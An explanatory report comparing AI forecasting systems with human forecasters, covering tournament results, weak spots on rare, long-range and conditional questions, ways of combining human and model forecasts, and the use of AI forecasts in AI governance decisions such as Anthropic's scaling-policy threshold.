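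Scaffolded bots were already ahead of part of the Metaculus projection when it was published on 16 May 2026. The spring tournament had closed to forecasts by then, and its team of the ten best scaffolded bots had almost matched the Pros, although the results came out only in September. This doesn't refute the projection, which concerned simple bots built on single models. No simple bot reached the top 20 in the spring ranking of individuals, so the best of them, based on GPT-5.1, must have averaged at least 10 points less than the average Pro on the shared questions. Metaculus doesn't upgrade these bots during a season, so that gap applies to models released in 2025.

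Later estimates put the date earlier. In July, Astral Codex Ten extended the leaderboard's trend to that month, added nine months of progress for scaffolding, and put the best AI systems at about 31 points against 36 for the Pros, which implied parity around the start of 2027. This was probably too cautious, since several people in the field said scaffolds were by then worth more than nine months. In November, Alexander wrote that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialized systems and would match top humans by the end of the year. No published comparison with the Pros has yet tested this for single models. Even if he is right, simple bots would match the Pros only about six months earlier than the June 2027 projection.

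## On which kinds of question do AI forecasters do worse?

The near ties on ForecastBench and Metaculus are averages, mostly over yes-or-no questions with short deadlines. There is much less evidence of parity on forecasts years ahead, events with a chance of about 1%, and what would happen if a government adopted some policy. These outcomes arrive too late or too rarely to score forecasters in the usual way, so researchers use simulated worlds and tests of logical consistency.

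### Question format

Besides yes-or-no questions, Metaculus asks for probabilities across several options, such as where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record, and for numbers, such as the average US gasoline price in April. The table shows the bot team's head-to-head score against the Pros in each format.

| Format | Second quarter 2025 | Spring 2026 | Questions in spring 2026 |
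|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 | 21 |

The bots gained about 12 points on yes-or-no questions and about 27 on each of the other formats, where they had been weakest. The remaining differences between formats are too small to be reliable. If scores varied as much within each format as they did overall, the 95% margins are about ±5 points for yes-or-no questions, ±8 for numeric and ±14 for multiple choice, so all three intervals include zero. Metaculus tells readers not to put much weight on the breakdown. Multiple choice was also the bots' worst format in the first quarter of 2025, but if the three formats were equally hard, the same one would come last in all three seasons one time in nine.

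The numeric result is surprising because models without a scaffold have estimated quantities poorly. Lee and colleagues tested 24 models on FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations compete. For each quantity, such as a civilization's size, a model gave a range that should have contained the outcome 90% of the time. The ranges contained only 22% to 77% of the outcomes because they were too narrow, in the wrong place, or both. Tournament bots may do better because they can look up recent data, or they may have been lucky on 21 questions.

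### Forecasts years ahead

ForecastBench's oldest forecasts are from July 2024, so no forecasts made two and a half years ahead have been checked against outcomes yet. Metaculus' bot questions resolve within months.

A forecaster who is accurate over a few months may not be accurate over years, partly because the same misjudgement can add much more error to a long-range forecast. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each month, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 1%. For the next three months, the forecaster says 3.0% when the true chance is 5.9%, which adds only 0.0008 to the expected Brier score. For the next ten years, the forecaster says 70% when the true chance is 91%, which adds 0.044, about 50 times as much.

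A forecaster who leans too far towards the status quo can therefore look excellent on questions that close next month. Metaculus prompts its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, since "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for a three-month question, but it could mislead a bot on a ten-year one.

Errors about growth also build up over time. In the FreeCiv test, Lee and colleagues asked for a number that the outcome should exceed only 25% of the time, but outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 56% of the time. They then gave 28 models measles records from US states, covering 1,339 outbreak seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. Cases twenty weeks ahead exceeded the models' 25% threshold 82% of the time. Every model erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error.

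These models mostly ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and with a good scaffold they might have looked up how measles spreads. The result is still a reason to be cautious about long-range forecasts of anything that can grow quickly, including epidemics.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports the opposite pattern in live forecasting on Prophet Arena, where several leading models beat the market price far in advance of the outcome but the market did better near it. The shortest lead time in that comparison is the last three hours, so "far in advance" is unlikely to mean years. Early market prices may also be a weak standard, since traders have little reason to tie up money in a contract that pays out much later.

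A direct test of ten-year forecasts would take ten years, and by then nobody would be using the systems that made them.

### Rare events

The Brier score barely separates forecasters who disagree about small probabilities. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.00990, and one who says 0.1% has 0.00998. The difference is 0.00008. Cassi's narrow lead over the superforecasters on market questions was 0.0047, nearly 60 times as large.

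The two forecasts can still justify opposite decisions. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, a 1% chance of it means an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 0.1% chance means $100 million. A measure that costs $500 million and prevents the disaster is worth buying if the chance is 1%, but not if it is 0.1%.

Luck makes the problem worse. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% probability that none of them happens, and then the forecaster who said 0.1% scores better than the one who said 1%. It would take about 1,900 such questions for the expected gap in Brier scores to be as large as its 95% margin of error, and about 1,000 with the logarithmic score.

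Judging forecasters only on disasters that happened rewards anyone who always exaggerates the danger. Lee and colleagues avoided this by choosing rare events according to how often they occurred in 1,000 replays of each simulated world. One of their simulations was Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, in which fires, plane crashes and other disasters happen at random.

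Language models overestimated the chance of rare events in two games, Micropolis and FreeCiv. The events in 940 Micropolis questions had an average chance of 1.5%, but the average forecasts of the 24 models ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less in Micropolis. The events in 300 FreeCiv questions had an average chance of 2%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. A forecaster who answered 5% every time would have beaten every model in both games, but would have needed to know beforehand that all the events were rare.

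These were individual models given only a written summary of each world, so the best forecasting systems may do better on real events. But as with measles, the models shared the error, so an ensemble of them would have overestimated the risks too. The method also can't reliably distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.3% chance, because an event with a 0.1% chance happens only about once in 1,000 replays.

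Bots with capped forecasts have a further handicap, since a bot with a lower limit of 5% cannot forecast 1% even if its research supports that.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely an outcome is if something else happens first, for example how likely unemployment is to rise if Congress passes a particular bill. The forecast can be scored only if the bill passes, so when bills have a 10% chance of passing, nine out of ten such forecasts are never scored. Even when a bill passes, a forecast of its effect can't be scored, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

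Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around November 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Researchers at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters. They were working on a new test, with results due in a few months. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts in their products.

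Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a policymaker's question. Alexander's example is whether a Democratic victory in 2026 would be bad for the economy in 2027. Voters may elect Democrats because the economy is already bad under a Republican president, and it may simply stay bad.

Suppose someone asks in 2025 how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if the Democrats win the next election and if they lose. There is a 40% chance that the economy will be bad by the election. The Democrats have a 70% chance of winning if it is bad and a 40% chance if it is good. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 60% if the economy was bad at the election and 20% if it was good. The chance of a bad economy in 2027 is therefore 42% if the Democrats win and 30% if they lose. Both conditional forecasts are correct, even though the election result has no effect on the economy.

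A causal forecast would compare the two election results while holding the earlier economy fixed. Alexander suggests that an AI system could do this by making a separate conditional forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances. With ten yes-or-no circumstances, there are 1,024 combinations, too many for people but feasible for a machine. At least one company does something similar, but no study has measured how well it works. The method fails if the list leaves out a circumstance that affects both the policy and the outcome.

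Simulations allow a direct test because a researcher can change one thing and replay the same game. For 400 questions about FreeCiv games, Lee and colleagues revealed one true fact about the future and asked the models to revise an earlier forecast. When the fact mattered noticeably, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them too far or not far enough, and on average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals.

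In another simulation, models forecast infections in a population of 5,000 after a vaccination campaign. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the campaign, so they took the vaccine into account. But on the same epidemics without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat standard textbook equations that used the same information.

In an earlier pilot by Lee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts became much less accurate when it was told about a real change to a FreeCiv game, whereas a dummy condition made almost no difference. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a larger test built on the same game, found that most of its eleven models predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance but estimated its size poorly. The models that were best at ordinary forecasts were not consistently the best at predicting the effects of interventions. A high score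 on ForecastBench or Metaculus is therefore weak evidence that a system can compare policies.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Researchers can find some errors before the outcomes are known, because related probabilities must be consistent. Suppose a model forecasts a 40% chance that a bill passes, a 50% chance that unemployment rises if it does, and a 30% chance that both happen. The first two forecasts imply that the third should be 20%, so at least one of the three is wrong.

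*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules of this kind and measures each violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the presidency, someone can sell it a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out at most $1. The paper's version of this measure gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its opposite add up to 90%, and forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110%. Both pairs are off by 10 points, but the first counts almost six times as heavily. This makes the measure useful for rare events, where the Brier score is least sensitive.

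Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters based on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions with known outcomes. The more a forecaster violated the rule for conditional probabilities, the worse its Brier score tended to be, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. Scores on a general knowledge exam predicted accuracy less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Violations of other rules also predicted accuracy much less well. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

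With so few forecasters and ten rules, some high correlations could be luck, though the conditional rule did well on both sets. Better models are also better at both tasks, which explains part of the correlation.

Consistency checks can be used to identify a bad forecaster, but passing them doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies several of the rules perfectly. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to agree with one another, the forecasts violated the targeted rules less often but did not reliably become more accurate.

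Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, clearly violated the rule about opposites on 58% of the questions from forecasting sites. Newer systems probably do better. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in August 2026 that they now take into account that probabilities add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Developers can already use these checks to compare systems on longer-range forecasts.

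### One-off events with little data

Good Judgment argues that its clients mostly ask about new situations with little data, where machines are "backward looking by definition". The argument has some force because a model can't calculate a base rate for something that has never happened. But people also reason from past cases, and the market questions on which Cassi narrowly leads include some unusual events. Good Judgment doesn't give separate scores for new and familiar situations.

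The closest look at such questions is *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a report by Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about US democracy. It covers 39 questions about whether particular threats to democracy will occur, such as a president suspending habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court). Each question has separate forecasts for 2025–2026 and 2027–2028. The report compares the Metaculus community's forecasts with those of AI systems from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch and, on six questions, with those of political scientists.

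The community's forecasts and the median AI forecast had a correlation of 0.88 for 2027–2028. The correlation was 0.65 on the questions whose events had not already happened in 2025–2026. It was only 0.30 on the remaining questions about 2025–2026, mainly because the two sides disagreed about whether some events had already taken place.

Sometimes the AI systems were right. The community gave a 7% chance to a senior military leader joining an election campaign, while Preseen forecast 100% and FutureSearch 99%. Both systems had found that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, was already running for Congress. FutureSearch also cited a government contract that settled another question, which the community had put at 13%. Metaculus then resolved both questions as Yes.

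On four other questions, at least one AI system gave a high probability because of events that Bright Line Watch did not think met the criteria. Preseen put 98% on a state losing its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, and FutureSearch put 61%, against 3% for the community and 5% for Mantic. If no state loses such a law by the end of 2026, Preseen's Brier score on that question will be 0.96. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found related mistakes when they gave models news articles. The news improved forecasts on some subjects but worsened them on others, where models put too much weight on rumours and recent events or lost track of what a term in the question meant.

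The AI systems also disagreed with one another. On whether at least two US judges or legislators would be victims of murder or attempted murder in 2027–2028, Preseen forecast 27%, Mantic 50% and FutureSearch 87%, while the community forecast 79%. When there are few precedents, the forecast can depend on which ones the forecaster counts. For example, the chance that the Justice Department will prosecute a leading opposition politician has a low base rate in the decades since Watergate and a high one in 2025 and 2026. Averaging the three systems' forecasts would give a moderate number without showing which period is the better basis for a forecast.

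For unlikely events, AI and community forecasts can also differ greatly in relative terms even when they are only a few percentage points apart. When the community gave an event in 2027–2028 a chance of 15% or less, the median AI forecast was within six percentage points in all but one case. But a six-point gap can mean 2% versus 8%, a fourfold difference in estimated risk.

None of this shows who forecasts such events better, because most of the outcomes are still unknown. According to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Mantic's forecasts are from 16 June and the community's are from 11 August, so the community also had eight more weeks of news.

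Bright Line Watch also asked the political scientists, Preseen and FutureSearch to assume that six of the events had happened and to forecast what would follow. The political scientists gave a 79% chance of charges and a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030 if the Justice Department announced an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition politician. In at least one of its explanations, FutureSearch's system failed to assume that the event had happened. Bright Line Watch suspects that some of the political scientists made the same mistake, but it had not asked them to explain their answers.

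Writing the questions can be as hard as answering them. Good Judgment says that in its trials, language models wrote questions that had ambiguous criteria or relied on data that didn't exist. People make such mistakes too. Metaculus had to annul one of the Bright Line Watch questions because it misstated how the government reviews mergers. The flaw came to light after Preseen and FutureSearch cited past mergers that might have settled the question.

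## Do people and models forecast better together?

The best human team and the best bot team on Metaculus now have very similar scores, and combining forecasters of similar accuracy can help a lot if they make different mistakes. Researchers have tried three ways of doing this: averaging a human forecast with a model's, letting people consult a model while they forecast, and showing a model the human forecast so it can revise its own.

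The idea of combining human and machine forecasts is older than language models. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition on geopolitical questions. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which reuses its data, the competition compared people with statistical time-series models and tested whether people forecast better when they could see the models' predictions. One system, SAGE, combined people and models and beat a human-only baseline. The statistical models could extend a data series but could not read the news or discuss a question, so the result is weak evidence about today's systems.

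### When a weaker partner still helps

Let a² be the Brier score of the better forecaster and b² that of the weaker one, so that a and b are their typical errors. If the better forecaster gets weight w, the combined forecast scores

w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)ρab,

where ρ is the correlation between the two forecasters' errors. The score is lowest when

w = (b² − ρab) ÷ (a² + b² − 2ρab).

Suppose the scores are 0.0784 and 0.09, so the typical errors are 0.28 and 0.30, and the correlation is 0.7. Then ρab is 0.0588, the best weight on the better forecaster is 0.0312 ÷ 0.0508 = 0.61, and the combined score is 0.071. Adding the weaker forecaster lowers the better one's score by almost 10%.

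The weaker forecaster deserves a positive weight whenever ρ is below a ÷ b, which is 0.93 here. The correlation therefore matters as much as the gap in accuracy:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the better forecaster | Score with best weight | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.078 | 0.080 |

With moderate correlations, a plain average is almost as good as the best weighting. At a correlation of 0.9, the plain average is worse than the better forecaster alone, and even the best weighting barely improves on that forecaster.

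High correlations are normal because these errors are distances from the outcome, so an unlikely outcome increases both forecasters' errors. If two forecasters independently say 20% and the event happens, both are off by 0.8. In the backtest where Bridgewater's system improved on market prices despite being less accurate, the published scores imply a correlation of about 0.82, below the limit of 0.94.

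### Showing the model what people think

Schoenegger and colleagues tested two of the designs in the second study of *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 to forecast the 31 Metaculus questions they had used to compare model and human crowds, then gave each model the human median and let it revise its forecasts. They warned in the prompt that single forecasters rarely beat a crowd median but that crowds are sometimes wrong.

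Both models improved, by 17% to 28%. A plain average of the model's first forecast and the human median did better still:

| Brier score | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Model after seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Average of model and human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The models moved their forecasts in the right direction, and moved them further when they had started further from the crowd. But always moving halfway to the human median, which is the same as averaging the two forecasts, was more accurate than the models' own adjustments. The advantage of averaging is small, and its significance tests (p = 0.011 and 0.001) overstate the evidence because they treat three runs of one model on one question as independent. The tests also don't compare the average with the human median alone, and a user who already has the human median needs that comparison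 to decide whether to add the model.

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested whether language models could improve existing forecasts on 4,974 resolved questions. Each question already had an outside forecast from a prediction market, a human crowd or a statistical model. They combined it with forecasts from four open models without web search, using weights fitted only on questions that had resolved earlier. The best of the four models had a Brier score of 0.0946, about 25% worse than the outside forecast's 0.0757. Adding the models still improved the score to 0.0732, a gain of 3.35% over the outside forecast alone (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

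The gains were larger for two sets of human crowd forecasts. Scores improved from 0.0716 to 0.0668 on the forecasting platform INFER and from 0.0582 to 0.0552 on crowd questions from ForecastBench. Gains were smaller on questions where many people took part. The models' combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most, where the gain almost vanished. A large crowd's forecast probably already reflects most of the information in a model's forecast, though busy questions may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

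The same study also tested the models after showing them the crowd's forecast. Their own scores improved slightly, from 0.102 to 0.098, but the correlation between their forecasts and the crowd's rose from 0.60 to 0.84. The gain from combining the two fell by more than half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007.

These are backtests, so any outcomes in the models' training data would exaggerate how much the models add. On 1,173 later questions the gain was similar (0.0023), but its interval included zero (−0.0004 to 0.0049). All four models were also much less accurate than the best systems of 2026, which would probably deserve more weight in a combined forecast.

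### Giving people an assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment with assistants, described in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023 they recruited people online and asked each to forecast six numbers that would be known about five weeks later. The analysis included 991 participants. The numbers included the dollar-rouble exchange rate, the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean in December, and Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power used to mine it.

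Some participants had a GPT-4-Turbo chatbot instructed to follow good forecasting practice, and others had one instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast. The table shows the average error of individuals and the error of each group's median forecast, on a scale that makes the questions comparable.

| Assistant | Individuals, six questions | Individuals, without Bitcoin | Group median, six questions | Group median, without Bitcoin |
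|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, good practice | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, biased | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

On all six questions, the good assistant cut individuals' errors by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference that was not significant. This is odd because the biased assistant's own forecasts were much worse. Its forecast of Mediterranean arrivals was 471% too high, while the good assistant's was 20% too high.

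The Bitcoin question may explain part of the puzzle. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin and entered numbers that were far too small. The median answer from the biased assistant's users was about 100,000 times as high, and so closer to the correct value. Without that question, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues excluded the question after seeing the data, so this explanation is plausible, but they had not planned to test it.

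Even then, people forecast better with bad advice than with none. The paper suggests that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that few members of the public know how many commercial flights operate in a day, and even a biased answer gives them roughly the right order of magnitude. If so, practised forecasters would gain less. The experiment found no difference in how much more and less skilled participants benefited, but it measured skill with only a few short questions.

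The experiment shows that a strong model helps ordinary people more than a weak one does. It didn't compare the assisted forecasts with the assistant's own on the same scale, so it doesn't show whether people improved on the model. It also had no group without a chatbot.

How people use an assistant may matter as much as which one they have. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) describes a pilot that compared 14 teams of three forecasting with a language model, and 12 teams forecasting without one, against Polymarket prices. Most people with the model either adopted its answer or used it to confirm a guess they had already made. A minority argued back and forth with it, and some of them matched or beat the market. This could reflect who those people were, or luck, because there were few teams and the styles were identified only afterwards.

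### Do people still add accuracy to the best systems?

Findings from 2023 studies of forecasting assistants may not hold for stronger models. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues compare forecasting to chess, where humans were stronger than computers until about 1994, a human partner could still make the difference for the next ten years, and computers were much stronger after that. They expected the human contribution to forecasting to be temporary too, if models became better at most of the skills involved.

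Research on human-AI teams in general has found that, on average, they do worse than the better partner alone, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*. The institute's researchers led a reanalysis and concluded that this finding is too pessimistic because it overlooks how people learn. Forecasters may learn slowly, however, because feedback on a question can take months to arrive.

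In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), people and newer models ranked 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise, before the outcomes were known. The people were 346 managers recruited online and three trained investors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual order, while the correlations for human rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Combining the best human with the best model gave 0.67, worse than the model alone.

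The weighting formula predicts such a drop when one partner is much weaker but still gets a large weight. But with 30 projects, the 95% interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.5 to 0.87, so the drop to 0.67 could be due to chance. Comparing the hybrid with the top model also puts the hybrid at a disadvantage, because nobody knew in advance which model would come first. In addition, the managers were not expert forecasters.

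The most important tests would pair the best systems with Pros or superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, argues that the answer is "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other", but it cites no test of the combination.

The Metaculus results allow a rough estimate of the gain from averaging the bots' and Pros' forecasts. If the bots give the actual outcome a probability of 60% and the Pros give it 50%, the head-to-head score is 18. The average of the two forecasts, 55%, scores about 0.4 points better than the midpoint of the two teams' scores. In general, if the head-to-head score on a question is h, the gain over the midpoint is at most h² ÷ 800.

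In spring 2026, the Pros' and bots' forecasts typically differed by 18 points on a question, so averaging them could have beaten the midpoint of the two teams' scores by at most about 0.4 points. The bots trailed the Pros by 1.25 points, which put that midpoint 0.6 points below the Pros. An equal mix would therefore have finished at least 0.2 points behind the Pros and at best about one point ahead of the bots, and 99 questions are too few to detect either difference. By the same calculation, the mix would have finished at least 7 points behind the Pros in the second quarter of 2025. In under a year, averaging with the bots went from clearly harmful to roughly neutral for the Pros.

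The calculation for summer 2026 is less certain. Wilson reports nearly equal scores, and the large p-value implies that the teams disagreed more than in spring. If the Pros again answered about 100 questions, an equal mix could have beaten them by up to about one point. Metaculus has both sides' forecasts on the same questions, so it could calculate the exact score without running another tournament.

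The Pros use AI tools for research, so the near tie is between people with AI and AI without people, and the people are not clearly ahead. This comparison comes closest to answering whether people and models forecast better together, but no Pros were assigned to work without AI, so it's unclear how much the people contributed and how much their tools did.

None of these tests shows that people still make the best current systems more accurate, but none could detect a gain of a point or less, so people may help slightly.

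People may be most useful for catching occasional gross errors. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, writes that AI agents can't always read web pages that people can, are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, and miss connections that other forecasters would make. He also asks how much human supervision the agents still need. The units mistake that lost nostreambot 80 points on a single question equals about 0.3 points per question over the spring season, slightly more than the gap between the Pros and the bots in summer. A person who looked only for impossible numbers and misread deadlines might have caught it without judging the probabilities. No study has measured this kind of checking, and a reviewer who overruled good forecasts too often would lose more points than they saved by catching mistakes.

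### When everyone consults the same model

Consulting a model makes people's forecasts more accurate but less independent of one another. In the assistant experiment, the biased chatbot cut individuals' errors from 0.67 to 0.47 on the five questions other than Bitcoin, but the error of the group's median rose from 0.15 to 0.28. People's errors were smaller with the chatbot but more often in the same direction, so they cancelled out less in the median. Including the Bitcoin question reverses the result, and Schoenegger, Park and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about crowds.

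This can happen even when the model is good and everyone uses it sensibly. Suppose 20 people each have a typical error of 20 percentage points, independent of one another, and a model has a typical error of 10 points. Each person's best forecast gives the model a weight of 0.8, which cuts their expected squared error from 0.04 to 0.008. But if all 20 do this, the squared error of their average rises from 0.002 to 0.0065, because every forecast now includes the model's error. If they forecast alone and the organiser adds the model once, with a weight of one sixth, the squared error falls to 0.0017.

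Real people's errors are less independent than that. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the group's squared error is 0.0134 without the model and 0.0069 when each person consults it. Adding the model once at the end instead, with the best weight, lowers the error to 0.0057. At both levels of correlation, people who consult the model give it the weight that is best for their own accuracy, which is more than is best for the group's.

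Using several models helps only a little because the leading ones make highly correlated forecasts, as Mantic's researchers confirmed in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026). Two analysts who consult different chatbots may therefore get much the same advice.

People can also count the same evidence twice. An MIT study, described in WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026), found that when an assistant repeats information people already have and they don't realise it, the assistant doesn't help and can make them less accurate. For example, if a poll moves an analyst from 50% to 75%, and a model using the same poll also forecasts 75%, the analyst might take the model's forecast as independent confirmation and go to 90%. If 75% was right, the analyst's expected Brier score worsens from 0.1875 to 0.21.

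The remedy is mostly for people and models to make their forecasts before seeing each other's, and to combine them only afterward. It also helps to give forecasters different pieces of evidence. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites work in which this led to more substantive revisions and less herding than giving everyone the same material.

Human and AI forecasts are getting harder to separate. Top forecasters already use AI, and Metaculus users and prediction market traders are free to do the same. When a community median agrees with an AI forecast, as it often did on the Bright Line Watch questions about US democracy, some of that agreement may come from people who asked a model before they answered. Nobody has published an estimate of how much.

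## When can an AI governance decision rest on an AI forecast?

Some decisions about AI already depend on forecasts. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic relied on its own expectations, but AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on many subjects, so a company or regulator could also consult one.

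The evidence for resting a governance decision on an AI forecast is good when the question resolves within months and someone can check the answer. It is weaker for questions about AI itself, because AI systems have roughly reached the standard of human superforecasters, who have often been wrong about AI.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two tests for the automation of AI research, and meeting either is enough. The first is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and it is plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. At double the rate, one year brings two years of progress. In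 the policy's example, if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, Zinner (2026) explains why the policy counts expectations. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, researchers have already done the work that caused it. Anthropic admits in its filings that it has recognised an acceleration only afterwards. If the data take three months to show a change and a safeguard takes six months to build, a company that waits for the data will have the safeguard nine months after the change.

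Outsiders can check observations more easily than expectations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. Both statements are true, but no measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

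Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing the company's forecasts for future models, among other material. The filing also doesn't specify which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Outsiders therefore can't score this forecast later, even though the company has acted on it.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to plans that include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, tests of Claude's behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. It does not commit the company to a pause. Separately, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

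Other parts of the policy also depend on forecasts, though less obviously. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Nobody can observe that directly, so the company has to forecast what such people would achieve with and without the model. Astral Codex Ten reports that Google DeepMind has used superforecasters to predict risks from one of its models. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and anyone making AI policy can use the results.

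### How well do people forecast AI progress?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, also made forecasts that were mostly too low.

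Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports more favorable results for human forecasters. It scored survey forecasts of benchmark results at the end of 2025, and the median forecasts were mostly close, with one clear miss. The table combines examples from both.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard maths problems), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
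| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Todd |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
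| AI solves a maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | about 2054 | September 2026 | Todd |

Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, when a jump from 2% to 4% should count the same as one from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in one period reaches 12% by the fifth period if it keeps gaining two points each time, but 64% if it keeps doubling.

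Both mistakes are easy to correct, and Todd's later forecasts were more accurate. Adjusting new forecasts upwards by the size of the old errors is therefore risky, because if forecasters have already corrected these mistakes, the adjusted forecasts will be too high.

The evidence that people underestimate AI is also narrower than it looks. Todd scored a set of forecasts that included Todd's own, and many of the questions depend on the general pace of AI progress, so a forecaster who misjudges that pace will miss all of them in the same direction. An older analysis of Metaculus forecasts, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, overestimated the pace overall. Lifland and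 Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to 75%. They were grading their own scenario, but Todd's estimate is similar, at 70% to 90%.

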